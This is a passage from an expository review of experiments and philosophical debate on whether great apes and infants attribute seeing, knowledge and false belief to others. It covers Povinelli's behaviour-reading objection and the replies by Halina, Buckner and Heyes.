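The second study used the same table to test false belief. It involved eight chimpanzees, six of which had already played the first game. The competitor always saw a piece of banana go into one of the three cups. An experimenter then either lifted the banana and put it back or moved it to another cup, while the competitor watched or while his view was blocked. The competitor chose a cup first, out of the subject's sight. The subject could then try for the banana or settle for a piece of apple in a cup that only she could reach.

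| What happens to the banana | Competitor's view | Cup he should choose | Subject's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put back in the same cup | Open | The one with the banana | Apple |
| Moved to another cup | Open | The one with the banana | Apple |
| Put back in the same cup | Blocked | The one with the banana | Apple |
| Moved to another cup | Blocked | The one it was in before | Banana |

The competitor has a false belief only in the last row, which is also the only row where the banana is still on the table when the subject's turn comes. When the competitor's view had been blocked, six-year-olds went for the good reward more often if it had moved than if it had gone back to the same place. The chimpanzees went for the banana more often when the competitor's view had been blocked (p = 0.006), and whether the banana had moved made no difference. They behaved as if a competitor who has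 missed the last event doesn't know where the food is, even in the third row, where he would find it.

This matches the 2001 experiment, where subordinates did no better against a misinformed dominant than against one that had seen nothing. Call and Tomasello observe that a subordinate who understood the dominant's mistake could have expected it to go to the wrong bag, and so should have got the fruit nearly every time.

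A failure by eight chimpanzees is weak evidence that the species lacks a concept, but this one is more informative than most because the same animals did respond to a competitor's ignorance in nearly the same game, so they evidently understood how it worked. Kaminski and colleagues offer three explanations and do not choose between them. Chimpanzees may be unable to represent beliefs at all. They may have the ability but be even less able than young children to set aside what they know to be real. Or it may take years of conversation to acquire the idea of a false belief. Three-year-olds did worse than the chimpanzees, since they paid no attention to what the competitor had seen, even when the game tested only whether they responded to ignorance. So failing this game is, by itself, weak evidence of what a subject understands.

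### What changed between 1997 and 2008

Call (2001) argued that cues alone could not explain the variety of social behaviour in some animals, and that an account in terms of knowledge fitted the data better. Call and Tomasello's 2008 review lists ten kinds of result on goals and intentions and sixteen on perception and knowledge, all obtained since their book. They argue that these results came from better experimental methods.

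Most of the experiments on goals separate what a person does from what he is trying to do, because the two are the same whenever an action succeeds. Chimpanzees begged harder, and left sooner, when a person was unwilling to hand over food than when he was trying but failing to do so, although his movements were similar. They chose a box that someone had acted on deliberately over one that he had acted on by accident. Six chimpanzees raised by humans watched a man switch on a light with his foot. When his hands were full, they mostly used their own hands. They copied him more often when his hands were free and he had apparently chosen to use his foot.

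Later tests of perception covered hearing as well as sight. In one set, a human competitor sat in a booth and would snatch the food away if she noticed a chimpanzee reaching for it. The chimpanzees reached through an opaque tunnel rather than a clear one, although they couldn't see her from where they sat. In another version, she sat with her head between her knees, and one tunnel had a noisy door and the other a silent one. The chimpanzees knew about the doors from a different context, and they used the silent one from the first trials.

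The begging experiment also gave a different result when the person's body faced the chimpanzee, so that she could hand over the food. Chimpanzees were then much more sensitive to whether she could see them than Povinelli and Eddy had found. They may have been using the direction of the body to judge who could give food and the direction of the face to judge who could see. Two people whose bodies both face the chimpanzee differ only in whether they can see, and apes use the eyes less than human infants do.

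Call and Tomasello summed this up as a "perception–goal psychology", in which a chimpanzee understands that others act because of what they want and perceive, but not that they may act on false beliefs. Their review left open the possibility that apes would show an understanding of false belief in some situations.

### Apes watch a man look for King Kong

Eight years later, a team that included both of them reported such a situation in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016). The team adapted the anticipatory-looking test that had worked with two-year-olds in 2007, making films for apes. They tested 19 chimpanzees, 15 bonobos and 7 orangutans in Leipzig and Kumamoto. An eye tracker followed each animal's gaze, and most of the apes were given diluted juice to sip from a tube, which kept their heads still.

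The films had to hold an ape's attention. In the first practice scene, a person in a King Kong suit hits a man on the back. The man fetches a stick, comes back and watches King Kong hide in one of two haystacks, then walks up between them and strikes the one where King Kong is hiding. A second practice scene repeats this with the other haystack. Each ape then saw one of two versions of the test.

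1. The man watches King Kong hide in one haystack and then move to the other. He goes through a door and shuts it, and King Kong runs away. The man should think that King Kong is in the second haystack.
2. The man watches King Kong hide in the first haystack and leaves. While he is gone, King Kong moves to the second haystack and then runs away. The man should think that King Kong is in the first.

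In both versions the man comes back with his stick and walks towards the middle. For four and a half seconds he approaches neither haystack in particular, and the film stops before he strikes. As in the test for toddlers, an ape relying on any one of the simpler cues, such as the last hiding place, would look to the wrong haystack in one of the versions. The second experiment had the same structure but a different plot, in which King Kong steals a stone from the man and hides it in one of two boxes.

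| | First look where the man wrongly believes the target is | First look at the other place | No look at either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks, version 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Haystacks, version 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Boxes, version 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Boxes, version 2 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

With the haystacks, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either place looked first at the one that fitted the man's mistake. If they had looked at random, a result at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten (p = 0.098). With the boxes, 17 of 22 looked first at the place that fitted his mistake (p = 0.016). The 29 apes that took part in both experiments looked first at that place significantly more often than at the other (p = 0.001), and this held for each version separately. The three species did not differ.

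The evidence from the boxes is clearly stronger than the evidence from the haystacks. Krupenye and colleagues ran the haystack films again with the same apes, each now seeing the other version. The apes looked first at the predicted haystack 19 times and at the other 12 times, a difference that is not significant on its own (p = 0.28) but is when combined with the first run (p = 0.039). Looking time also showed no effect for the haystacks, though it did for the boxes. When the team swapped the roles so that King Kong did the searching, 28 of 41 apes looked at neither place, probably because they kept watching King Kong.

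The films don't seem to have revealed where the man was heading. He looked at a marker midway between the two places, and twelve people who saw only his approach could not tell which one he would go to. The apes had never seen him search while he was mistaken, so they couldn't have learned during the experiment what he would do. The toddler study had excluded participants who failed the practice scenes, but the ape study did not. When the team excluded such apes as a check, 22 remained and the result held.

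Ignorance might explain the choices in the banana game but not these looks, because both haystacks were empty by the time the man came back.

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2017), in *Eye tracking uncovered great apes' ability*, compared this test with the earlier ones that apes had failed. The first difference they considered was that this test recorded eye movements. An ape only had to look, whereas the banana game required a chimpanzee to predict a rival's choice, work out what that choice would leave behind and then pick a cup. Krupenye and colleagues allow that the apes may have an "implicit" understanding of belief, less flexible than the human kind. But the easier measure can't fully explain the apes' success, because two earlier studies with monkeys had also used spontaneous looking, and the monkeys succeeded when the agent's belief was true and failed when it was false.

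The team also concedes that a subject could pass its test, like the one for toddlers, by following the rule that agents search for things where they last saw them. The team writes that, at minimum, apes can predict that a man will go to where he last saw an object, even though the apes know it is no longer there.

### Pointing for a partner who has not seen

The most recent evidence comes from cooperation with humans, the setting in which chimpanzees had done so badly in the 1990s. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (2025), Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye tested three bonobos. A treat was hidden under one of three cups while a human partner either watched or had his view blocked. The partner then waited before choosing a cup, and if he found the treat, the bonobo got it. The bonobos pointed to the right cup sooner and more often when the partner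 had not seen the treat being hidden.

So at least some apes not only exploit a rival's ignorance but also act to inform a partner whose ignorance keeps them from getting food. Results from three animals can show that the ability exists in the species, but not how common it is. Because the partner was always either informed or uninformed, never misinformed, the result is evidence that apes attribute knowledge and ignorance, not false belief.

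### One explanation or a rule for each test

As with the infant studies, a sceptic can propose a behaviour rule to explain each experiment above, and Daniel Povinelli has long argued that such rules are enough. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, say that each rule explains only its own experiment, which gives the approach an "ad hoc feeling", "especially since there is rarely any concrete evidence" that the animals had the experience needed to learn the rule. An ape that avoids food a dominant has stared at may have learned to do so from many fights. It is harder to say where it would have learned to open the quieter of two doors when a woman had her head between her knees, or to anticipate which haystack a man with a stick would go to.

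Call and Tomasello also argue that behaviour rules can't explain how chimpanzees imitate, because such rules only help an animal predict what others will do. Chimpanzees copy what a person was trying to do when the attempt failed, and they don't copy his use of a foot when his hands were full. The argument seems right about predictive rules, though a sceptic could propose a different kind of rule, about which movements are worth copying. The argument also applies only to a small group, since all the chimpanzees in the imitation studies were raised by humans.

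They also argue that apes and infants should be judged by the same standard. Many of the ape experiments copy experiments with infants, so anyone who explains the ape results by behaviour rules has to explain the infant results the same way. This challenges people who credit infants but not apes with mindreading. People who doubt that either can read minds can accept the comparison and keep their view.

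The strength of the argument from variety depends on the mental state. For perception it is strong. The tests involve sight and sound, rivals and partners, remembering and hiding, and no single rule proposed so far covers them all. There are fewer tests for knowledge, but the swapped competitor and the game of turns each ruled out a rule that had explained the earlier experiments. For false belief, the apes watched two films with the same structure, and they could have passed both by following one familiar rule. In response, Krupenye and colleagues cite the other evidence on apes, and experiments in which apes seem to use their own experience of a barrier to judge what someone else can see through it. An ape that understands seeing and knowing is more likely to understand belief than one that doesn't. But chimpanzees had passed tests of seeing and knowing for years while failing every test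 of belief, so success on those tests can't replace evidence about belief itself.

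## The behaviour-reading objection and the logical problem

Tomasello and Call complained that sceptics invent a new behaviour rule for each experiment, but the sceptics' strongest argument doesn't depend on any particular rule. Nobody can observe another's mental states directly, so a mindreader has to infer them from things it can observe, such as which way a rival is facing. But an animal that can observe those things could also learn what rivals do when they face that way, and so predict their behaviour without inferring mental states. If this holds for every mindreading hypothesis, each one has a behaviour-reading counterpart that makes the same predictions. Philosophers call this the logical problem.

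### Povinelli's objection

In the 1990s Daniel Povinelli thought that well-designed experiments with enough animals could reveal what chimpanzees understand about seeing, and his own experiments with buckets suggested that they understood very little. Halina (2015) notes in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* that after chimpanzees began to pass such tests, Povinelli and his colleagues argued instead that experiments of this kind could not provide evidence of mindreading even in principle.

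Povinelli and Vonk (2003) set out the new argument in *Chimpanzee minds*. They credit chimpanzees with more than trained reflexes. Under their "behavioural abstraction hypothesis", a chimpanzee that has often seen others purse their lips and bristle their hair forms a general category, the threat display, and expects charging or hitting to follow. They write that everyone in the debate agrees that chimpanzees have mental representations. The disagreement is about whether these represent only kinds of behaviour or also the mental states behind them.

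One of their examples is a subordinate male who covers his erect penis with his hand while watching a dominant male. A rich interpretation credits him with knowing that the dominant can't see what his hand hides. But to judge what the dominant can see, he has to register which way the dominant is facing. If he also knows how dominants behave when they face a rival with an erection, that is enough to explain why he covers himself. The rich interpretation credits him with this knowledge, which he must have anyway, and adds an idea of what the dominant sees. Its defenders haven't explained what that idea contributes to his behaviour.

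Povinelli and Vonk treat the food-competition experiments in the same way. Subordinates got more food when experimenters replaced the dominant that had watched the food being hidden with one that hadn't. Povinelli and Vonk argue that a subordinate needs to know only that the first dominant was there, facing the food, and will probably go for it, and that the second wasn't there and probably won't. They expect the same reply to apply to every improved experiment, so that "control will chase control with no end in sight".

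This might look like mere redescription, but Povinelli and Vonk give a reason to take the possibility seriously. They suppose that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could already form behavioural categories, and that humans later evolved a further system that reinterprets the same behaviour in terms of minds. In that case the two species would do many of the same things, and human observers would see mindreading in chimpanzees whether or not it was there. (Halina points out that this account shows only that such an animal is possible, not that chimpanzees are like that.)

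Researchers designed experiments around competition for food because chimpanzees naturally compete for it. Povinelli and Vonk argue that natural situations are the least informative, because those are where evolution is most likely to have given the animals specialised knowledge of behaviour.

Later papers stated the objection in more general terms. Povinelli and Vonk (2004), in *We Don't Need a Microscope to Explore the Chimpanzee's Mind*, wrote that the techniques then in use "cannot add a single bit of evidence in unique support" of mental-state reasoning in chimpanzees. Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence*, a paper about theory of mind in animals, made behaviour reading the null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until an experiment refutes it. They looked for evidence that an animal had performed a cognitive task it could not have performed without representing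 mental states, and found none for any nonhuman species.

The best-known version for infants is much more specific. In a 2005 commentary on Onishi and Baillargeon's looking-time experiment, Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested that the 15-month-olds might be relying on a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. The rule is simple, and an infant could plausibly learn it at home. It also makes definite, testable predictions, and these were wrong for the infants who heard one woman tell another where the ball had gone.

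Povinelli's objection can't go wrong in this way, because it doesn't commit him to any one rule. A sceptic can always add another.

### Lurz's recipe

In *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, Buckner quotes the philosopher Robert Lurz's general three-step procedure for constructing such rules.

1. State the mindreading hypothesis: the animal expects an agent to do something because the agent is in a certain mental state, and agents in that state tend to do it.
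2. Identify the observable facts about the agent's behaviour or surroundings from which the animal must have inferred the mental state.
3. Remove the mental state from the hypothesis and put those observable facts in its place.

The result is a complementary behaviour-reading hypothesis. Roche, in *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*, illustrates it with a child who correctly expects her dog to chase a bone across the yard. On the mindreading hypothesis, she notices that the dog's eyes are open and that nothing blocks its line of gaze, judges that the dog sees the bone, and believes that it runs after bones it sees. On the complementary hypothesis, she notices the same things and believes that her dog runs after a bone when its eyes are open and nothing blocks its line of gaze.

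The recipe applies just as easily to the experiment with one piece of food in the open and another behind a barrier.

| | Mindreading hypothesis | Complementary behaviour-reading hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| What the subordinate notices | An opaque barrier stands between the dominant's eyes and one piece of food, and nothing stands between them and the other | The same |
| What she infers from it | The dominant sees only the piece in the open | Nothing about the dominant's mind |
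| What she knows about dominants | They go for food that they see | They go for food to which they have a clear line of gaze |
| What she expects | The dominant will go for the piece in the open | The same |
| What she does | Goes for the piece behind the barrier | The same |

The controls fit into the table too. Subordinates did not treat a transparent barrier as a hiding place, so a "clear" line of gaze must mean one not blocked by an opaque object. A sceptic can add this without making the behaviour-reading account more complex than the mindreading one, since a mindreader also has to know that animals can see through some barriers and not others. In the experiment with the swapped dominant, the subordinate notices whether this particular dominant was at the open door, facing the food, when the food was put in its present place. If it was, both a mindreader and a behaviour reader conclude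 that the dominant will go there, but only the mindreader concludes that it knows where the food is.

Ordinary lean hypotheses can be tested against the mindreading hypothesis. The "evil eye" hypothesis, for example, made a different prediction from the mindreading hypothesis in the turn-taking game with cups, and the chimpanzees' choices counted against the evil eye. Experimenters can rule out such rivals one at a time. As Roche explains, the logical problem concerns only hypotheses based on the same observations that a mindreader would use.

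### The argument, premise by premise

The lecture slides *Three Responses to the Logical Problem* set out the argument in numbered steps. A slightly fuller version distinguishes two conclusions that are easily confused.

1. An animal can attribute a mental state only on the basis of facts it can observe.
2. So every mindreading hypothesis has a complementary behaviour-reading hypothesis that uses the same facts.
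3. The two hypotheses predict the same behaviour.
4. A result that both hypotheses predict is not evidence for one over the other.
5. Weak conclusion: the experiments done so far do not discriminate between mindreading and behaviour reading.
6. Strong conclusion: no behavioural experiment could discriminate between them.

The weak conclusion allows for a better experiment, and Povinelli and Vonk proposed one. A chimpanzee would try on two buckets of different colours and learn that she can see through only one of them. She would then choose which of two people wearing the buckets to beg from. According to Roche, Lurz accepts the strong conclusion for some mental states, including simple seeing, but thinks a decisive test is possible for others.

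Other philosophers soon applied the objection to the sceptics' own proposals. Kristin Andrews argued that Povinelli and Vonk's experiment was open to their own criticism, and Buckner argued the same about a design by Lurz. Twenty years after his book *Folk Physics for Apes*, Povinelli wrote that his earlier optimism about what experiments could reveal "requires considerable dampening". The sceptics have thus moved towards the strong conclusion, partly because their objection applies equally to their own experiments.

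Premise 1 is hard to deny, since the alternative is telepathy, but Roche thinks it is incomplete. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal. A teacher who predicts that a student will call them unequal relies both on the student's open eyes and on how the lines look to the teacher. If an animal had learned that others respond to things as they look to the animal itself, it might use its own experience in the same way without attributing any experience to others. So tests that draw on the subject's own experience must rule out an additional lean hypothesis.

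Premise 2 is true, but the recipe proves only that a complementary hypothesis exists, not that any real animal has the rule. Sceptics reply that a mindreader also has a lot to learn. It must learn that a bucket over the head stops people from seeing, which seems no easier than learning that people with buckets over their heads don't respond to begging. This reply is fair when each cue bears on only one kind of behaviour. But when many cues each bear on many kinds of behaviour, a mindreader may have fewer links to learn, and some researchers have based an argument from economy on this difference.

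Premise 3 holds only if the behaviour reader already has the relevant rule. Suppose a subject has never seen how anyone behaves while wearing a bucket of a certain colour, but knows from wearing it herself that it lets in no light. A mindreader could work out that a person wearing it won't see her begging, while a behaviour reader would have no rule to apply. Povinelli and Vonk designed their bucket test to exploit this difference. In the food-competition experiments, a behaviour reader would already have a rule to apply, because chimpanzees have spent their lives watching where others look and what they do next.

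Premise 4 is a claim about evidence in general, and it is where the defenders of mindreading have concentrated their attack.

### No special problem for animals

Halina argues that if the logical problem ruled out evidence of mindreading, it would rule out evidence for any scientific theory. In 1958 the philosopher Carl Hempel called the general difficulty the "theoretician's dilemma". Physicists use unobservable magnetic fields to explain why a compass needle turns when a current flows through a nearby wire. If the theory is right, the current and the needle's movement are reliably connected, so a physicist could write a law connecting the two directly and leave out the field. It seems to follow that successful theories never need their unobservable parts.

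Halina compares the chimpanzee to the physicist. A chimpanzee that reads minds works out what a rival can see from where the rival is facing, and uses this to predict what the rival will do. The more accurate its predictions, the more reliably the rival's behaviour must follow from where the rival is facing, and the easier it is for a sceptic to explain the predictions without supposing that the chimpanzee thinks about seeing. So no positive result can rule out behaviour reading, however good the experiment. The same would be true of a human adult who took the test without speaking.

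Halina calls the sceptics' position a "second-order behaviorism". B. F. Skinner, whose argument prompted Hempel's paper, wanted psychologists to do without unobservable causes of behaviour. Povinelli and his colleagues let psychologists credit chimpanzees with memories and abstract categories, but do not accept that chimpanzees credit one another with anything unobservable. Hempel thought that the possibility of removing a theoretical term is no reason to remove it if the theory works better with it, and Halina thinks the same about mindreading.

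This reply defeats the strong conclusion, at least as an objection specific to animal mindreading. If chimpanzees can't be shown to attribute seeing simply because a direct rule would predict the same behaviour, then by the same reasoning nobody can have evidence for magnetic fields. The reply doesn't defeat the weak conclusion, because someone can reject an impossible standard of proof and still think the existing experiments are poor.

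Halina uses John Stuart Mill's "method of agreement" to argue that the existing experiments are good evidence. Researchers can't change what a rival sees without also changing something visible, such as the angle of his head or the position of a barrier, so no single experiment can show whether chimpanzees are responding to what he sees or to the visible signs of it. But researchers can vary those signs across experiments. Chimpanzees treat others as unable to see when they face away, when their eyes are closed, and when something opaque is in the way. In the tunnel experiment, the chimpanzees had to rely on what the competitor would be able to see, because they couldn't watch her looking. Halina argues that if these situations have nothing visible in common, the chimpanzees must be grouping them by what the other individual can't see.

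Lurz answers that the situations do have something visible in common, since in all of them the other individual has no direct line of gaze to the food. Halina accepts that a shared cue would undermine the evidence if sceptics could find one. But experiments can check whether chimpanzees respond to a particular cue, so a sceptic who claims that they do can't also say that such experiments are uninformative in principle.

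Sceptics could also answer that behaviour reading is a serious rival theory and not just a null hypothesis. Halina replies that a serious theory would have to specify, before the results come in, which rules chimpanzees have. So far, the sceptics have proposed only the rules needed to explain existing results.

*Three Responses to the Logical Problem* accepts Halina's claims about Hempel but not her conclusion from Mill. Dogs, ringtail lemurs and marmosets also respond to what others can see, at least in some situations, and it is far from clear that they do so the way chimpanzees do. An animal might track what others see across a wide range of situations without representing their seeing, just as people may do much of their own tracking with simple cues.

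Halina has a partial defence, because she took her definition of mindreading from the sceptics Penn and Povinelli. They count an animal as a mindreader if it has and uses an internal variable that changes reliably with another's cognitive state. By that definition, tracking what others see across very different cues is mindreading, and the weak conclusion is false for seeing. But if mindreading requires more than reliable tracking, Mill's method can't show that an animal has it.

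### A hypothesis that cannot fail a test

Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, attacks premise 4. She draws on the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo, who holds that data support a hypothesis only if they come from a severe test, one that would probably have shown the hypothesis to be false if it were. In Halina's example, a marathon runner weighs 50 kilograms before and after a race, on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more. The two readings are good evidence that the runner didn't lose five kilograms. They are also consistent with the claim that the runner lost less than half a kilogram, but they don't support it, because a loss of 800 grams would have produced the same readings.

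Halina argues that the mindreading hypothesis has passed severe tests and behaviour reading hasn't. The mindreading hypothesis predicted that chimpanzees stealing food would reach through an opaque tunnel rather than a clear one. If the type of tunnel had made no difference, a well-run experiment using the usual standard of statistical significance would have had less than a one in twenty chance of confirming the prediction.

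The behaviour-reading hypothesis ran no comparable risk of being refuted. If the chimpanzees had ignored the difference between the tunnels, sceptics would have said that chimpanzees don't understand seeing. The chimpanzees did respond to the difference, and sceptics attribute this to a rule about tunnels. Halina compares this reasoning to Mayo's Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a board and then draws the target around the holes.

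This argument has a serious gap. The one-in-twenty figure is the risk of a false positive if the tunnels make no difference to the chimpanzees, but the tunnels could make a difference for some reason other than mindreading. If chimpanzees were behaviour readers with a large stock of good rules, most of the experiments would have had the same results. So the experiments severely tested the mindreading hypothesis against the hypothesis that chimpanzees are insensitive to what others can see, but hardly tested it against behaviour reading.

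Halina concedes that animals might behave like mindreaders for other reasons, but she thinks this unlikely because so many predictions have succeeded. How unlikely it is depends on how many good rules one expects a chimpanzee to have, and the two sides disagree about that.

Her argument about the burden of proof is stronger. She thinks experimenters should take a behaviour rule seriously if there is independent reason to believe that the animals follow it, but not if its only support is the result it explains. If experimenters had to exclude every such unsupported rule, they could never finish. D'Arcy and Povinelli's 2002 proposal met this standard. They suggested that subordinates in the first competition experiments might have avoided the visible food because the dominant's approach scared them, and researchers already knew how subordinates respond to dominants. Cecilia Heyes, herself a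 sceptic about animal mindreading, also complains that most of the proposed behaviour rules come from common sense and are unconstrained by evidence.

So the severe-testing argument defeats the weak conclusion when sceptics show only that some rule would fit each result, but not when they propose a particular rule and give evidence for it. The rule that people look for things where they last saw them is in a much better position than most. It fits the toddler study of 2007 and the ape study of 2016, and Perner and Ruffman can't have devised it to fit them because they published it in 2005.

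Still, neither study was a very severe test of the rule. If the toddlers or apes had looked at random, a defender of the rule could have said that they hadn't learned it. The experiment with the spoken message tested the rule more severely, because the rule and the belief reading predicted opposite patterns of looking.

### Seeing or line of gaze

Buckner thinks the dispute is really about what would make a state in a chimpanzee's brain represent seeing rather than line of gaze, not about experimental method. He points out that the same question arises for every representation.

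People recognise cows by their look, sound and smell, so a person's concept of a cow correlates more reliably with that combination of signs than with cows. A horse disguised to look, sound and smell like a cow would fool almost anyone. A sceptic could say that people never think about cows, only about cow-like looks, sounds and smells. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content. A representation is supposed to be about something in the world, but it is most closely connected to the evidence for that thing. Buckner argues that every application of Lurz's recipe produces a case of this problem.

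Hardly anyone accepts the cow sceptic's conclusion, so a theory of representation must explain how a state can represent a thing rather than just the evidence for it. Buckner considers several theories that appeal to what a representation is for. For example, a subordinate chimpanzee attends to a dominant's line of gaze because she wants to avoid a beating, and the dominant attacks her because he sees her take the food. If chimpanzees were blind and found things by touch, line of gaze would not matter to her. On some of these theories, even a state that responded rigidly and only to line of gaze could count as representing seeing.

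Buckner expects sceptics to feel cheated by this, as if something lesser had simply been renamed mindreading. He therefore proposes a stricter criterion, adapted from the philosopher Fred Dretske, that depends on how an animal learns. An animal represents seeing if it can notice when its present cues mislead it and revise them so that it better tracks what others actually see. It need not be able to learn every cue, and it may still make mistakes.

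To apply this criterion, researchers could test whether chimpanzees learn to ignore the gaze of an agent that turns out to be blind. They could also arrange an enclosure so that a subordinate sees the barriers from one place and the food from another, and must combine the two views to work out which food is safe.

A sceptic could accept the criterion and say that chimpanzees' learning only brings them closer to tracking line of gaze. Buckner replies that chimpanzees have no need to track line of gaze for its own sake. He also applies this standard to a case where it favours the sceptic. Chimpanzees choose stone hammers that suit the hardness of the nuts and the distance they have to carry the stones, which suggests that they represent weight. Povinelli thinks they represent only how much effort it takes to lift a stone. Buckner can't make the same reply to Povinelli, because effort matters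 to chimpanzees in itself.

However, it depends on a view of representation that sceptics can reject. Buckner argues that whether the existing experiments distinguish mindreading from behaviour reading depends on what it takes to represent something, which neither side has specified. He doesn't claim to have refuted the weak conclusion. If a sceptic requires a fully general concept of seeing, current experiments don't show that chimpanzees have one. Buckner notes that even undergraduates who are good at algebra judge equations differently when the spacing between the symbols changes, so people might not meet so strict a standard either.

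The strong conclusion is harder to defend, because a sceptic who holds it needs a theory on which people can represent cows on the basis of how they look and sound, but chimpanzees can never represent seeing on the basis of gaze.

### When the rule covers every cue

Buckner criticises Lurz's design by applying the sceptic's recipe thoroughly. In the design, a red screen makes a yellow banana look orange to a dominant chimpanzee, which has learned that orange bananas are fake. Lurz thought that only a subordinate who understood how the banana looked to the dominant would know it was safe to take, because he assumed that a behaviour reader would use line of gaze alone. But a mindreader would also need to know about the screen and the banana's colour, so the recipe requires the behaviour reader to know about them too. The behaviour reader could then treat "a yellow thing behind a red screen"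 and "an orange thing in the open" as situations in which others behave alike.

Buckner illustrates this kind of grouping with the example of a Japanese colleague learning to drive in Germany. In Japan, a flashing red light late at night means stop, and a flashing yellow light means the driver has right of way. In Germany, the colleague saw a driver slow down at a flashing yellow light when there was no other traffic. He concluded that drivers there treat flashing yellow the way drivers in Japan treat flashing red, so he expected traffic on the crossroad not to give way to a driver facing flashing yellow. He could predict what other drivers would do without considering what they thought.

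This complementary hypothesis succeeds, but the behaviour reader it describes is no longer simple. To match a mindreader in every experiment on seeing, she must put open eyes, a clear screen and an unobstructed path in one group, and closed eyes, a turned back, an opaque barrier and a bucket in another. She must use these groups both with rivals who want her food and with partners who might give her some, and add new cues to the right group as she meets them. The only obvious reason to group the cues this way is that they affect whether someone can see.

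Penn and Povinelli accept that it is "a bona fide example" of mindreading, in their sense, to treat visibly different patterns of behaviour as one class because the same cognitive state lies behind them. So a sceptic who makes the behavioural rule broad enough to cover every cue has described an animal that meets Penn and Povinelli's definition.

A narrower rule is a real alternative to mindreading because it fails in some situations. An animal with a fixed list of five cues won't know how to respond to a sixth, and one that relies on line of gaze will wrongly treat a blind rival as able to see. Experiments can therefore refute narrow rules. A sceptic could propose a rule so broad that no experiment could refute it, but it would no longer be clearly different from mindreading. The sceptic can still insist that an animal could group situations correctly without thinking of them as cases of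 seeing. That claim needs a theory of what it takes to represent seeing, and showing that some rule fits the data doesn't provide one.

For belief, the sceptic has less need for such a broad rule. The rule that people look for things where they last saw them is still narrow, and if "saw" keeps its ordinary meaning, a subject that follows it already attributes seeing, though not belief. This rule can explain the behaviour of the apes that watched a man look for King Kong, but it has trouble with infants who allow for what someone has said.

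## Explanations from novelty, attention and memory

Povinelli argues that some behaviour rule could explain any result, without specifying which one. Cecilia Heyes shares his doubts about the evidence for mindreading, but she names specific processes that could have produced it. Infants and apes notice what is new, lose track of things when distracted, and remember one thing when they see another that went with it. These processes apply to boxes and balls as much as to people, and psychologists have studied them for decades, so an experiment could show that her explanations are wrong.

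### Movement towards green

Heyes (2014), in *False belief in infancy*, reviewed more than 20 experiments on children under about two and argued that low-level novelty could explain nearly all the results. On this account, infants look longer at a display when its colours, shapes and movements are new compared with what they took in earlier in the session. Heyes calls this novelty low-level because infants can detect it by seeing an arm-like shape move towards something green, without recognising that a woman is reaching for a toy.

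Infants may take in something different from what researchers show them. In many species, an event that closely follows another can disrupt memory of the earlier one, an effect called retroactive interference. It contributes to a well-known mistake in infancy, in which a baby who sees an object go into a new hiding place and is then distracted searches in the old one. To give an actor a false belief, researchers usually have her miss an event and then reappear. Heyes thinks the actor's sudden return makes infants forget what happened just before it. On this account, a procedure meant to change what infants think the actor believes instead changes what they remember.

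In Onishi and Baillargeon's toy watermelon experiment, all the practice trials involved movement towards the green box, so a reach for the yellow box should normally seem newer to the infants. Heyes assumes that a toy moving towards the yellow box looks enough like an arm moving towards it that infants who remember the toy's movement will find the later reach less new.

| What infants saw after the practice trials | What the actor's return makes them forget | Which reach is newer to them |
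|---|---|---|
| The empty yellow box slides while she watches | Nothing | Yellow |
| The toy moves to yellow while she is away | The move to yellow | Yellow |
| The toy moves to yellow while she watches | Nothing | Green |
| The toy moves to yellow while she watches, then back to green while she is away | The move back to green | Green |

In all four versions the infants looked longer at the reach in the last column, which is also the one that conflicts with the actor's belief. The novelty explanation needs a further assumption for the two green rows, because the infants had seen three movements to green and only one to yellow. In the supporting notes to *False Belief in Infancy*, Heyes points out that a sight becomes less novel with repetition but more novel again as time passes, and suggests that the recent move to yellow outweighed the three older ones. She proposes testing this by varying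 the number of practice trials and the delays. With enough practice trials, the yellow reach should become the more novel one in every row, a reversal that belief attribution does not predict.

Heyes gives distraction a more direct role in her explanation of the anticipatory-looking study by Southgate and colleagues. In the films, a phone rang, the actor turned her head, and the bear then moved or removed the ball. Heyes suggests that the ringing and the head turn also distracted the toddlers, so that they missed or forgot what the bear did next. On this account, they had last noticed the ball on the right in one version and on the left in the other. They then looked at the window above where they themselves thought the ball was, because a hand had appeared above the ball in the practice films. This prediction matches the results in both versions and doesn't depend on the actor's beliefs,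 or even on where she last saw the ball.

The account can also explain two results that are hard to explain with the rule that people search where they last saw things. One comes from films that Kovács and colleagues showed to seven-month-olds, in which nobody searches for anything. Heyes notes that the practice films ended with the ball rolling back behind the screen and the screen falling to reveal it. On her account, when the agent missed the ball's final exit, his return disrupted the infants' memory of that exit, so they expected the familiar ending and looked longer at the empty space. The pile of boxes that replaced the agent in a control film also appeared abruptly, and could have had the same effect.

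The other troublesome result comes from experiments in which someone tells the returning agent where the ball is. In a 2008 version by Song and colleagues, 18-month-olds looked longer when the agent reached for the box after hearing "The ball is in the cup", but longer when the agent reached for the cup after hearing "I like the cup". According to Heyes, the first sentence makes infants picture the ball in the cup, so a reach for the cup seems less new, while the second gives them nothing to picture. She calls this imaginal novelty.

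A single set of assumptions therefore covers a large part of the evidence that Scott and Baillargeon cite for belief attribution. The account depends mainly on interference, which has to erase only the events that the actor missed. If infants still know where the toy is after the actor comes back, the account fails, and there is some evidence that older infants do. In the helping study by Buttelmann and colleagues, a man missed the toy's move to a new box and then came back. Most 18-month-olds fetched the toy from the new box, which required remembering the move. In the 2025 pupil study, nine-month-olds made memory errors that fit Heyes's account, but 18-month-olds did not. Neither experiment used the films that Heyes was explaining, and locking the boxes in the helping study may have helped infants remember where the toy was. Still, forgetting is more plausible for a seven-month-old than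 for the two-year-olds tested in 2007.

### Two penguins and a key

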